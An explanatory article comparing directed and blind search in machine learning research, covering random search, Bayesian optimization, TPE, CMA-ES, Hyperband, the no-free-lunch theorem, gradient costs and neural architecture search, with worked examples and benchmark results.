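# How much directed design outperforms blind local search in machine learning research

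## Blind and directed search, and how to measure the difference

Machine learning research is in large part a search for designs. A design is what a developer decides before a system starts to learn, such as the size and wiring of a neural network, the rule that adjusts its weights, the settings of that rule, or sometimes a whole program. Theory rarely identifies the best design in advance, so researchers try candidates and compare results. In a blind search, they draw candidates at random or make random changes and keep those that help. In a directed search, they use knowledge, a statistical model or earlier results to choose each candidate. Most people in the field take for granted that directed search does better, but the size of its advantage has to be measured. That size affects how much research skill matters, how far extra computing power can replace it, and how fast AI systems could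 improve the designs of other AI systems.

### One small problem, searched several ways

Suppose a developer is training a network to sort photographs and still has to choose its learning rate (the size of the step by which training adjusts the network's weights) and its depth (the number of layers). With 20 possible learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, and depths from 1 to 50, there are 1,000 possible designs. These make up the *search space*, the set of designs a search may try. An *evaluation* consists of training one design and scoring it, here by its accuracy on photographs held back from training. The *budget* is the limit on the search, which could be a number of evaluations, hours of computing or dollars. Here it is 50 evaluations.

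*Random search* uses the budget for 50 independent draws from a fixed distribution over the 1,000 designs and keeps the best. Earlier results don't affect which designs it tries later.

*Blind local search* starts from one design, for instance a learning rate near 0.01 and eight layers, and changes it at random. The learning rate moves up or down a notch, or the network gains or loses a layer. If accuracy improves, the change stays; if not, the search undoes it and tries another. Simple evolution does this with a population of, say, ten designs, copying the better ones with random changes and dropping the worst. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a more thorough method, hill descending, which examines all the neighbours of the current design and moves to the one with the lowest cost. They point out that every neighbour examined counts as an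 evaluation, including those the search doesn't choose. A design in the photograph example has up to four neighbours, so a single move can use three or four of the 50 runs.

*Directed search* means choosing each new candidate for a reason. Bayesian optimization, for example, uses the runs so far to fit a model that predicts accuracy from learning rate and depth, then tries the settings that look most promising under that model. An experienced engineer may not need a model. If the training error shoots up in the first minute, the steps are probably too large, so the engineer cuts the learning rate tenfold and leaves the depth alone.

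Blind and directed search differ in degree. Herbert Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that human problem solving consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He traced the selectivity to feedback from the paths already tried and to experience with similar problems. Random search has neither. Blind local search has feedback, but uses it only to accept or reject each change. An engineer has both, and also learns from details of each run beyond its final score.

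### Where the knowledge sits

Every search has a *proposer*, which generates the next candidate. Most also have a *selection loop*, the rule that decides which earlier candidates to keep and show to the proposer. Knowledge can enter the search through either. It can also enter when someone defines the search space, where it is easy to overlook.

Suppose that only learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 work well. If the developer spaces the 20 values evenly from 0.00001 to 1, the lowest is too small and the next is already about 0.05, so the search space contains no good design. If each value is instead a fixed multiple of the one before, eight of the 20 fall in the good range. This raises the *density of good designs*, meaning the share of the search space that reaches a given standard, from zero to as much as 40%. Random search will now look like an excellent method, but the improvement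 came from the developer's choice of spacing.

This distinction matters most when the proposer is a language model. In *code evolution*, a language model rewrites earlier programs and a selection loop keeps the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with a much simpler procedure, which gives the model the same prompt many times, runs all the programs it writes, and keeps the best one. The paper calls this random sampling, which is statistically correct because each program is an independent draw. But the model has learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics, so *independent sampling* is a better name here. The procedure lacks the selection loop of code evolution, but its proposer is equally well informed.

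Code evolution and independent sampling both draw on the language model's knowledge, so when code evolution wins, the margin measures what the loop adds. Both methods need the same prompt, because expert hints in a prompt also inform the model's proposals. If code evolution doesn't win, that is evidence against the particular loop, but it doesn't settle whether directed search beats blind search. To measure what the model's knowledge contributes, an experimenter would have to keep the loop and replace the model with random edits to the program text.

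Gideoni and colleagues use another baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, in which the model sees a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without error, regardless of their scores. Comparing it with independent sampling isolates the benefit of seeing earlier programs, and comparing it with full code evolution gives some idea of how much selecting the best ones adds.

### Two ways to state an advantage

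There are two natural ways to measure how much a directed search outperforms a blind one. The *gain at equal budget* is the difference in final score when both have used the same resources. The *budget multiplier* is how many times more resources the weaker search needs to reach the same score. In *COCO*, a paper on a platform for testing optimization algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) plot the best score so far against the number of evaluations. A vertical cut through the curves gives the gain at equal budget, and a horizontal cut gives the multiplier. They prefer the multiplier because "ten times faster" means the same thing on any problem, whereas halving an error may be trivial on one problem and nearly impossible on another. The gain at equal budget is still useful to a developer with a fixed number of runs, such as 50.

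Random search needs few draws to find a design that ranks well within its search space. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws lands in the best 5% is $1 - 0.95^n$, regardless of the size of the space or the number of settings. The developer's 50 runs give a 92% chance, and 59 give just over 95%. But the best 5% is only a relative rank, and in a badly chosen space even those designs may be useless. Narrowing the target also raises the number of draws needed roughly in proportion, so hitting the best 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000.

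Then there is the question of what further draws buy. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score as a function of the number of random trials. They had a practical reason, which *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) restates: with a small tuning budget a small model may look better than a large one, and with a larger budget the order can reverse. If the scores of random designs follow a normal distribution, the expected best of them rises very slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for it, in standard deviations above the mean:

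$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

That comes to about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

The same improvement can look small when measured in accuracy and large when measured by the number of random runs needed to match it. Suppose random designs average 90% accuracy with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 random designs should then score about 92.5%. If a directed search reaches 93.2% in 100 runs, its gain is only 0.7 points, but random search would need about 1,000 runs to match it.

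The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. On a task that a program either solves or does not, a directed search might succeed on its 90th attempt and random search on its 110th. At a budget of 100 attempts, the gain is the largest possible, but the multiplier is only 1.2. Hansen and colleagues also describe cases where one of the measures fails. If both searches reach the maximum score within the budget, the gain is zero even if one got there much earlier. If the weaker search never reaches the target, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the multiplier.

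The multiplier also depends on whether the experimenter counts training runs, compute or elapsed time. Proposing a random draw takes almost no compute, but a language model uses tokens for each proposal. If a proposal takes as much compute as the training run itself, a tenfold saving in runs is only a fivefold saving in compute. The saving in time can also be smaller than the saving in runs, because a hundred random draws can run at once on a hundred machines, while a search that learns from its results has to wait for them.

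### A design with seven parts

The normal distribution is a good model when each setting matters a little. Other designs work only when several things are right together, and for those the multiplier can be very large. If a design needs seven particular parts, and a random choice has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right, random search has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting all seven at once, so it needs about 10 million trials on average. A stepwise search that can score each part separately needs about ten tries per part, or 70 in all.

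Simon gave an earlier example, a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar working blind would expect to try fifty billion billion combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar would expect to need only 500 tries. Simon added that the example may exaggerate the saving, because he had treated all arrangements as equally probable.

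Blind local search falls between these extremes. Here the score is the number of correct parts, and it doesn't show which ones they are. The search starts with all seven wrong, redraws one part at random, and keeps the change if the score rises. When $k$ parts are still wrong, a try succeeds with probability $(k/7) \times (1/10)$, so the next success takes $70/k$ tries on average. The whole search takes an average of $70 \times (1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/7)$, or about 181 tries. Fixing the last part takes 70 of these, because by then most changes land on parts that are already right.

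The table adds a better-informed proposer, one that gets each part right half the time.

| Average trials needed | Each part right 1 time in 10 | Each part right 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws of all seven parts | 10,000,000 | 128 |
| Change one part at random, keep it if the total rises | 181 | 36 |
| Settle one part at a time, with a score for each | 70 | 14 |

Nearly all of the reduction in trials in the left-hand column comes from having a score that rewards partial success. Knowing which part to work on reduces them by a further factor of 2.6. On the same problem, the advantage over random search can therefore be several orders of magnitude larger than the advantage over blind local search, so a claim that directed search "beats blind search" means little unless it specifies the baseline. The knowledgeable proposer in the right-hand column does better with no feedback,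 at 128 trials, than an ignorant proposer does with a working selection loop.

The example is idealised, and three things can spoil it. The most damaging is a score that gives no credit for partial solutions. If the design scores zero until all seven parts are in place, the ignorant searcher can't improve it one part at a time and again needs millions of trials. In an intermediate case, where the score rises only when a whole group of parts is right and the groups contain three, three and one, the search takes 1,000 + 1,000 + 10 = 2,010 trials. The proposer's knowledge is more valuable when there is no partial credit, because independent draws from the better-informed proposer still take only 128 trials. Researchers who evolve learning algorithms from elementary operations have measured how often good designs turn up by chance in real search spaces.

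Noise also increases the number of evaluations a search needs. Suppose each correct part adds one point to the score and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The search must then run each design about 32 times to tell a one-point improvement from luck with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), which turns the 181 trials into nearly 6,000 evaluations. Without these repeats, a search can pick lucky designs over good ones. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in automated searches for agent designs, where the winners scored well during the search but did worse than a simple majority vote on fresh problems.

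Blind local search can also get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose the best shallow network uses a learning rate of 0.01, and the best deep network, which performs better, uses 0.001. Starting from the best shallow network, adding a layer alone or lowering the learning rate alone makes performance worse, so blind local search rejects both changes. Random search avoids this problem because it doesn't choose each trial by modifying the current best. Someone who knows that the deep network needs a lower learning rate can also avoid it by changing both settings together.

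### The no-free-lunch theorem

If the answer varies this much with the problem, one might still hope that some kind of search is better on the whole. A theorem that Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 appears to rule this out. It concerns a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores. Consider every function $f$ that assigns a score to each design, and take any two search algorithms, $a_1$ and $a_2$, counting only evaluations of designs not tried before. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after $m$ evaluations. Then for every $m$ and every such sequence,

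$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

When all functions are weighted equally, every algorithm produces each sequence of scores equally often, so any performance measure based on those scores comes out the same. Bayesian optimization therefore does no better than random search. As Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, an algorithm that looks for low scores even does as well as one that looks for high scores.

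Averaged over all possible functions, past results carry no information about untried designs, so no search method can gain by using them. Any set of scores is followed equally often by every possible next score. If two neighbouring learning rates gave 92% and 93%, for example, the next one is still equally likely to give any score.

Training runs do not meet the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorem. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* explains that, over a set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which design gets which score, for any function in the set, must produce another function in the set. For the photograph network, scattering the 1,000 accuracies at random over the 1,000 designs would have to give an equally plausible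 problem. Any nontrivial limit on how steeply scores can change between neighbouring designs, or on the number of local optima, breaks this condition. The theorem also depends on the finite setting. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that it fails for functions on the real numbers except in a few extreme cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a good deal of structure.

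None of this shows that a given directed method works. Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, and insists that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. The structure of real problems supports the choice of a particular algorithm only when someone says what that structure is and how the algorithm exploits it. Wolpert and Macready therefore warned that one should be very wary of generalising from a few sample problems to others. Experiments have to measure the size of the advantage, and the theorem is a reason to expect that size to vary between them.

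### What a gradient is worth

The advantage of one kind of direction, the gradient, can be calculated. The gradient of a function of $d$ numbers is the list of its $d$ slopes, which together show the steepest way up or down. A searcher who can only evaluate the function can estimate the slopes by finite differences, evaluating once at the current point and once more after nudging each number in turn, which takes $d + 1$ evaluations. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which is used to train neural networks, instead works backwards through the steps of the calculation. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method gives all $d$ slopes for a constant multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, whatever $d$ is. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3. For a network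 with a million weights, the method therefore takes about as much computation as three evaluations, while finite differences take a million and one.

A searcher without gradients can save function evaluations by testing only one random direction at each step. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyses this approach for convex problems, which are bowl-shaped and so have no inferior local minima. After $k$ steps in $d$ dimensions, its bound on the error shrinks as $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{k}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{k}$ with gradients. The paper also proves that no method limited to pairs of function values can improve on that rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The guaranteed error is therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times larger after the same number of steps, and matching the guarantee with gradients takes $d$ times as many steps. With 10,000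 dimensions, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

These are worst-case figures, and the penalty can be smaller in practice. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of weights without computing a gradient. Evolution strategies perturb all the weights at random many times, score each perturbed model, and shift the weights towards the perturbations that did well, so they propose changes blindly but use the feedback in a directed way. A penalty proportional to the number of weights would have made this hopeless. Yet according to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a population of 30 was enough, where people had long assumed it would take thousands. Presumably a model that has already learned a great deal can improve in many directions, so a random one often helps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that training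 from scratch still takes large populations.

Most research decisions have no gradient to follow. A network's depth changes by whole layers, and a finished training run often gives the developer only a single number. Gasnikov and colleagues note that when a value comes from a measurement or an outside program, there is no chain of calculations to work back through to get a gradient. Whoever chooses the next design needs another source of direction, and the one that takes the least compute is a statistical model fitted to the runs already done.

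## Hyperparameter tuning: random search against model-based search

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training starts, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. Examples include the photograph network's learning rate and depth, the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment), and the strength of any penalty on large weights. Small models train in seconds or minutes, so researchers can repeat whole searches many times and compare the search methods fairly closely.

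### Why grids waste trials

For years the usual method was grid search, often with some manual adjustment. The developer picks a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination, so the number of runs multiplies with each setting added. A grid also wastes runs when some settings matter much more than others. If accuracy depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the batch size, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. If 5% of the learning-rate range gives good results, the grid has about a 15% chance of hitting it and random search 37%, according to an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

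*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search on eight image-classification data sets, five of them made from handwritten digits. An earlier study had tuned small neural networks on these data sets with grids averaging 100 runs. Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 random designs for each data set from roughly the same search space. With seven settings to tune, eight random runs matched or beat the grid. When they added options for preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 runs to beat the grid consistently. With 64 or more, it found better designs than it had in the narrower space.

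Bergstra and Bengio then fitted a model of accuracy against the settings, and found that only one to four of the seven had much effect on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between data sets, so no single grid would have suited all eight. On the plain digits, four to eight random runs often did as well as much larger searches. Bergstra and Bengio inferred that the best designs filled between an eighth and a quarter of the search space, and found it hard to imagine any method doing much better. When good designs are that common, an informed method can improve very little on random search.

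They also tested random search on a harder case, tuning the 32 settings of deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered network. They compared it with an expert's combination of grid and manual search. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one, while the expert did better on the other two. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a 2011 paper, found random search unreliable for these networks and got better results with methods that choose each trial based on earlier ones.

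### One round of Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is the best-known method of that kind. Suppose the developer of the photograph network has finished 15 runs, and the best reached 92% accuracy. The search starts its next round by fitting a *surrogate model*, which estimates scores much faster than training does, to the 15 pairs of settings and scores. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For any untried settings, it predicts an accuracy $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them.

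An *acquisition rule* then turns these two numbers into a single measure of how worthwhile a trial would be. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new design would beat the best score so far, $f^*$, counting a failure as zero:

$$EI = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 92%. Design A is close to the current best design, with a predicted accuracy of 92.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Design B is in an unexplored region, with a prediction of 91.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A is much more likely to beat 92% (an 84% chance against 37%), but probably only by a little. A's expected improvement is 0.22 points and B's is 0.38, so the search trains B.

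The search adds the result to the other 15 and refits its model. If B reaches only 90.5%, the predictions for that corner become lower and more certain, and the search may well try A next.

Model-based search is directed in that it uses the scores of earlier trials to choose later ones. It starts with no knowledge of neural networks, apart from the assumption that scores vary smoothly and whatever the developer built into the search space. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a retrospective talk, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) say that the first 10 to 20 trials are therefore close to random. They say the method works well for smooth problems with up to about five settings, but that the number of trials a Gaussian process needs grows exponentially with the number of settings.

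### TPE and CMA-ES

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings the good runs had, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings. TPE splits the trials so far into a better group, containing a fixed fraction of them, and a worse group (*Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, 2023). It then estimates how densely each group covers the search space by placing a small bump on every trial and adding up the bumps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) writes the densities as $l$ for the better group and $g$ for the worse. TPE favours settings where $l/g$ is high.

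Suppose the better group holds the top five of 20 trials. If four of those five had learning rates near 0.001, but only three of the other 15 did, the ratio of these shares is $(4/5)/(3/15) = 4$, and the next trial will probably use a learning rate near 0.001. The word "tree" refers to settings that exist only if another setting has a certain value, such as an option for the third layer of a network that may have only two. The original TPE models each setting separately, so it can miss interactions between them, such as a deep network needing a lower learning rate than a shallow one.

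CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works with a population. In each generation it draws candidates from a normal distribution around a current centre $m$:

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim N(0, C)$$

The step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the cloud of candidates spreads, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. After scoring the candidates, CMA-ES moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half and stretches the cloud along the directions in which they lay. If a higher learning rate helps only with a larger batch, the cloud gradually becomes a diagonal ellipse, and later draws tend to raise both together. The step size grows when successive moves of the centre point the same way, and shrinks when they cancel out.

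CMA-ES draws each candidate at random from a distribution that it adjusts using the results of all earlier generations, so it is much more directed than simple evolution. It is weaker on small budgets because the distribution takes several generations to reach a useful shape, and with ten settings the standard population is ten candidates per generation. It also works with continuous numbers, so it is awkward to use for choices such as which of two kinds of network to train. Researchers have since compared both methods, along with other classical tuners, against language-model agents.

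### Random search with twice the budget

By 2016 Bayesian optimization was the dominant approach, and its developers had repeatedly shown it beating random search. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) examined the size of that advantage in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization and Infinitely Many Armed Bandits*. They tested TPE and SMAC, a Bayesian method that uses a collection of decision trees as its surrogate, on 117 data sets. The search space covered 15 kinds of classifier and 18 kinds of preprocessing, with 110 hyperparameters in all. They gave each search one hour per data set and ran it 20 times.

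Both Bayesian methods ranked ahead of random search on test error, but random search ranked ahead of both when Li and colleagues let it run for twice as long. The differences were small, with every method's test error within half a percentage point of ordinary random search's on nearly all the data sets.

If random search overtakes model-based search when given twice the time, the budget multiplier is less than two, at least for a typical data set in this collection. One objection is that an hour may have been too short for the model-based methods to learn anything. In *Hyperband*, an online introduction to the work, Jamieson replies that the search space had an effective dimension of about 15, that more than half of the data sets allowed at least 200 trials, and that a quarter allowed 400.

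Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about directed search in general. To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues switched off a component that starts the Bayesian search from settings that had worked on similar data sets, although it had helped in earlier work. They therefore measured only the value of feedback within a single search. The Bayesian methods also had a larger lead on the validation data, which they used to choose between designs, than on the test data. Some of their gain was overfitting, where a design scores well partly by luck on the examples used to select it.

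### Early stopping makes trials cheaper

Li and colleagues concluded that speeding up random search might help more than improving its proposals. Most bad designs already look bad early in training, so finishing those runs wastes computing time. Their method, Hyperband, builds on an older procedure called successive halving, but usually keeps a third of the designs at each stage rather than half. In Jamieson's example, it trains 81 random designs for one pass through the data, keeps the best 27 and trains them for three passes, then nine for nine passes, three for 27 and one for 81. Each stage uses 81 passes, so searching all 81 designs takes 405 passes, the same as training five designs to the end.

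Successive halving can drop a design that starts slowly. A low learning rate often looks poor after one pass and very good after 80. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with fewer designs and longer first stages, ending with a version that trains five designs in full.

When Li and colleagues tuned an image-recognition network with eight hyperparameters on three data sets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. It was 70 times faster on another classifier, whose training time grew with the square of the amount of data, so short trials on small samples took almost no time. Hyperband tested over 250 designs on that problem, while the other methods tested three. The speedup fell to sixfold on a problem with only three settings, where random search could cover the space well. There was little speedup on the 117 data sets, because many models trained in a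 few seconds and startup took up most of the time.

Every design that Hyperband tries is a random draw, and feedback only determines how long each one trains. Hyperband therefore has no advantage over random search for a given number of designs, but its advantage for a given amount of compute is often greater than anything Bayesian optimization achieved in the same experiments. *BOHB* (2018) reports that Hyperband's lead over random search typically shrinks at large budgets, because it still depends on random draws to find a good design. BOHB therefore keeps the early stopping and replaces the random draws with proposals from a model much like TPE. Jamieson and Talwalkar, who had been sceptical of Bayesian optimization, say the combination works very well in practice. They have also heard that language-model developers do something similar, training several small models, enlarging the best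 ones, and repeating.

### How the multiplier can be two or a hundred

The NeurIPS 2020 black-box optimization challenge had a very different result. Entrants' optimizers tuned standard machine learning models on real data sets, without human help and on hidden tasks. Each optimizer had 128 trials, in 16 rounds of eight, and was scored on the validation performance it reached. The baselines were random search and several open-source optimizers with their default settings. The organisers concluded that Bayesian optimization is clearly superior to random search. The most commonly quoted figure from the challenge is that random search would need more than a hundred times as many trials to match the best entries.

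This result and a multiplier of less than two are closer than they seem when converted into scores. By the formula in the previous section, the best of 128 random draws is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 256 is at 2.8 and the best of 12,800 is at 3.9. If the standard deviation is one accuracy point, a twofold advantage is therefore worth 0.2 points and a hundredfold advantage is worth 1.3.

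Real scores also have a ceiling, and close to it the same multiplier improves the score even less. Near a smooth peak, the shortfall from the best possible score grows with the square of the distance from the peak. To cut the shortfall to a tenth, a design has to be about 3.2 times closer ($\sqrt{10}$). If $d$ settings matter, the share of random draws that land this close is smaller by a factor of $10^{d/2}$, which is 100 for four settings. So a hundredfold multiplier could mean finishing 0.01 points below the best possible accuracy instead of 0.1. A developer with 2,000 held-out photographs couldn't detect this difference, because the standard error of a 90% accuracy is about 0.7 points at that sample size.

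A directed search can take that last step quickly if it has learned the shape of the peak, but learning the shape takes more trials when there are more settings. Even a rough description of a peak, as a quadratic function of $d$ settings, has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients, which is 15 coefficients for four settings and 136 for 15 settings. The challenge's tasks each involved one standard model, usually with a handful of settings, so 128 trials were plenty. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 200 trials would barely have been enough to determine the 136 coefficients, even without noise and without the choice among 15 classifiers.

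The choice of score also matters. The challenge ranked optimizers by validation performance, which they were directly optimizing, while Li and colleagues looked at test error, where part of the Bayesian lead disappeared. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. Still, running random search for longer is often enough to get a good model if spare machines are available. The hundredfold figure matters to people who need the last small improvement and can measure it.

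### Recent benchmarks and the value of earlier tuning

*carps* (2025), a framework for testing optimizers, includes 3,336 tasks and 28 optimizers. The gap between random and model-based search varies a good deal with the task, and recent results suggest that knowledge from earlier tuning can help more than feedback within a single search.

Thale-Bombien, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *BBOmix*, tested tuning methods on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it, using biological measurements such as gene activity. They trained 1,000 random designs on each of 35 tasks and stored the scores in a table, so that an optimizer could look up a score instead of training a network. TPE's gains over random search were modest and did not appear on every task, while methods that reused results from other tasks helped. The size of the table limits the advantage an optimizer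 can show, because random search would find even the best of the 1,000 designs after roughly 1,000 draws. At a budget of 100 trials, the multiplier over random search therefore can't be much above ten.

The benchmark also shows that the score being optimized can be a poor measure of what users need. The optimizers minimised reconstruction error, but a biologist wants a compressed version of the data that helps to identify, say, cell types. For three of the four architectures, lower reconstruction error was closely associated with greater usefulness for such tasks on most data (rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). On one kind of data the correlation was around zero or slightly positive, so even a perfect search for low reconstruction error would have brought no practical benefit.

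A much larger multiplier comes from *Beyond Foundation Models*, in which Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) worked with models for tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets. For each kind of model, they tried 4,000 random designs on 4,000 synthetic data sets, then selected a small group that beat random groups of the same size as often as possible. On a new data set, a developer trains only the selected designs and keeps whichever does best on validation data. No run depends on another's result, so all of them can go in parallel. On a benchmark of 51 real data sets, 200 selected designs beat random search with any number of designs up to 4,000, which implies a multiplier of more than 20.

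The 200 designs behind that figure came from the same pool of 4,000, so a search through the whole pool also tries all of them. It can only do worse by picking one of the others that looked better on validation data but performed worse on test data. At that budget, the selected group's advantage comes from leaving out designs that do well on validation data by luck. Chistyakov and colleagues aimed for this. Throughout the selection, they chose designs on validation data and scored them on test data, which favors designs whose results hold up.

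The gain is again much smaller when measured in scores. On a broader benchmark of 142 data sets, with 25 designs per data set for most models, three of the four models gained between 5 and 28 Elo points over random selection. Elo is a rating based on pairwise wins, and a 28-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. These three models did worse than with random designs on some groups of data sets, most often where the test data came from a later period or from different groups than the training data. The fourth model gained on every group of data sets, by up to 76 points, or about 61% wins.

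The selection also took 16 million training runs for each kind of model. If every later use saved 3,800 runs, and all runs count equally, about 4,200 uses would make up for them. That many runs is reasonable for a list of settings that ships with popular software, but not for one developer with one model. Real data sets were more informative per run, but there were only 182 of them, and the benefit of adding more levelled off. With synthetic data, the benefit was still growing at 4,000 data sets.

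Prior knowledge, such as a software library's default settings, doesn't always help the search, though. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested whether starting near the defaults speeds up the search, and found no statistically significant advantage over starting at random across three optimization packages, three kinds of model and five data sets.

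## Neural architecture search: why random search came so close

Hyperparameter tuners usually leave the network's architecture fixed. Neural architecture search also automates the choice of which operations a network performs and how they connect. The early methods were elaborate and required a lot of computation, and their inventors compared them with random search only in passing. When other researchers made the comparison properly in 2019 and 2020, most of the advantage disappeared. The reasons help explain when directed search is worthwhile.

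### Cells, controllers and shared weights

A whole network has too many parts to search over directly, so most methods search for a *cell*, a small block of operations, and stack copies of it according to a fixed plan. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, describe a typical cell for a language model. It has eight nodes, and each node takes its input from one earlier node and applies one of four simple functions. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, which gives $8! \times 4^8$ cells, or about 2.6 billion. A program draws a cell at random by picking an input and a function for each node.

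The first well-known searches used a *controller*, a second neural network that generates an architecture one choice at a time. The search trains each architecture, scores it, and adjusts the controller by reinforcement learning so that choices leading to high scores become more likely. This is directed search because the scores shape later proposals.

Regularized evolution, which Real, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), is a blind alternative. It keeps a population of trained architectures. At each step it samples a few of them, copies the best of the sample with one random change, trains the copy and adds it to the population. Then it removes the oldest member, even if that member has the highest score. An architecture that scored well by luck is therefore eventually removed, and a lineage survives only if its new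 members also score well when they are trained.

These searches trained every candidate from scratch. Li and Talwalkar list about 10,000 CPU days for a controller that designed a language-model cell, 2,000 GPU days for the image network NASNet-A, and 3,150 GPU days for AmoebaNet-B, found by regularized evolution.

*Weight sharing* cut the computation needed for a search by a factor of hundreds or more. The search trains one large network that contains every possible cell. To score a candidate, it switches off the rest of the network and runs the candidate with its existing weights. ENAS, a controller-based method from 2018, used weight sharing to complete a search in about half a GPU day. DARTS also makes the choice of operations continuous. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of all the possible operations, and gradient descent adjusts the mixture along with the ordinary weights.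 At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share.

The search network is usually small, with eight cells where the final network has 20, so the researchers then build the larger network from the winning cell and train it from scratch. The published accuracy is that of the retrained network, so it depends on the search space and the quality of the final training as well as on the search.

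### Random search with a fair budget

The paper that introduced ENAS compared it with a single random architecture. The DARTS paper used eight random architectures for language and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS used and stopped training poor designs early, so they could try more than 300 language-model cells and more than 700 image cells.

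The experiments used the two standard tests of the time, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Penn Treebank is a body of English text, and models are scored on it by perplexity. A perplexity of 56 means the model's uncertainty about the next word equals that of an even choice among 56 words.

| Search | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
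|---|---|---|
| Random search, earlier baseline | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% (best run 2.85%) | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% (best run 2.71%) | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as published | best run 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |

Random search with early stopping performed about as well as ENAS. The often-quoted CIFAR-10 test errors of 2.85% for random search and 2.89% for ENAS are each method's best run, and random search averaged 3.03% over ten training runs. On Penn Treebank, Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3, and the ENAS cell reached only 58.6 when trained with the DARTS code. DARTS beat the early-stopping baseline on both benchmarks, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was 0.27 percentage points, or 27 of the 10,000 test images.

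Another experiment combined random search with weight sharing. At each training step, the method picks a random architecture and updates only the weights that architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and retrains the best. This did slightly better than DARTS on text and slightly worse on images, so DARTS's gradient-based choice of operations seemed to add little once both methods could evaluate architectures without much compute.

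That result was partly luck, since a second run on Penn Treebank ended at 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% error. It was also partly the product of directed design, because the researchers had tuned the random search. With the settings that DARTS used, the random search's cells averaged 3.45% error on CIFAR-10 after the first retraining, compared with 2.94% for DARTS. Longer training, a larger search network and other changes brought the average down to 3.03%.

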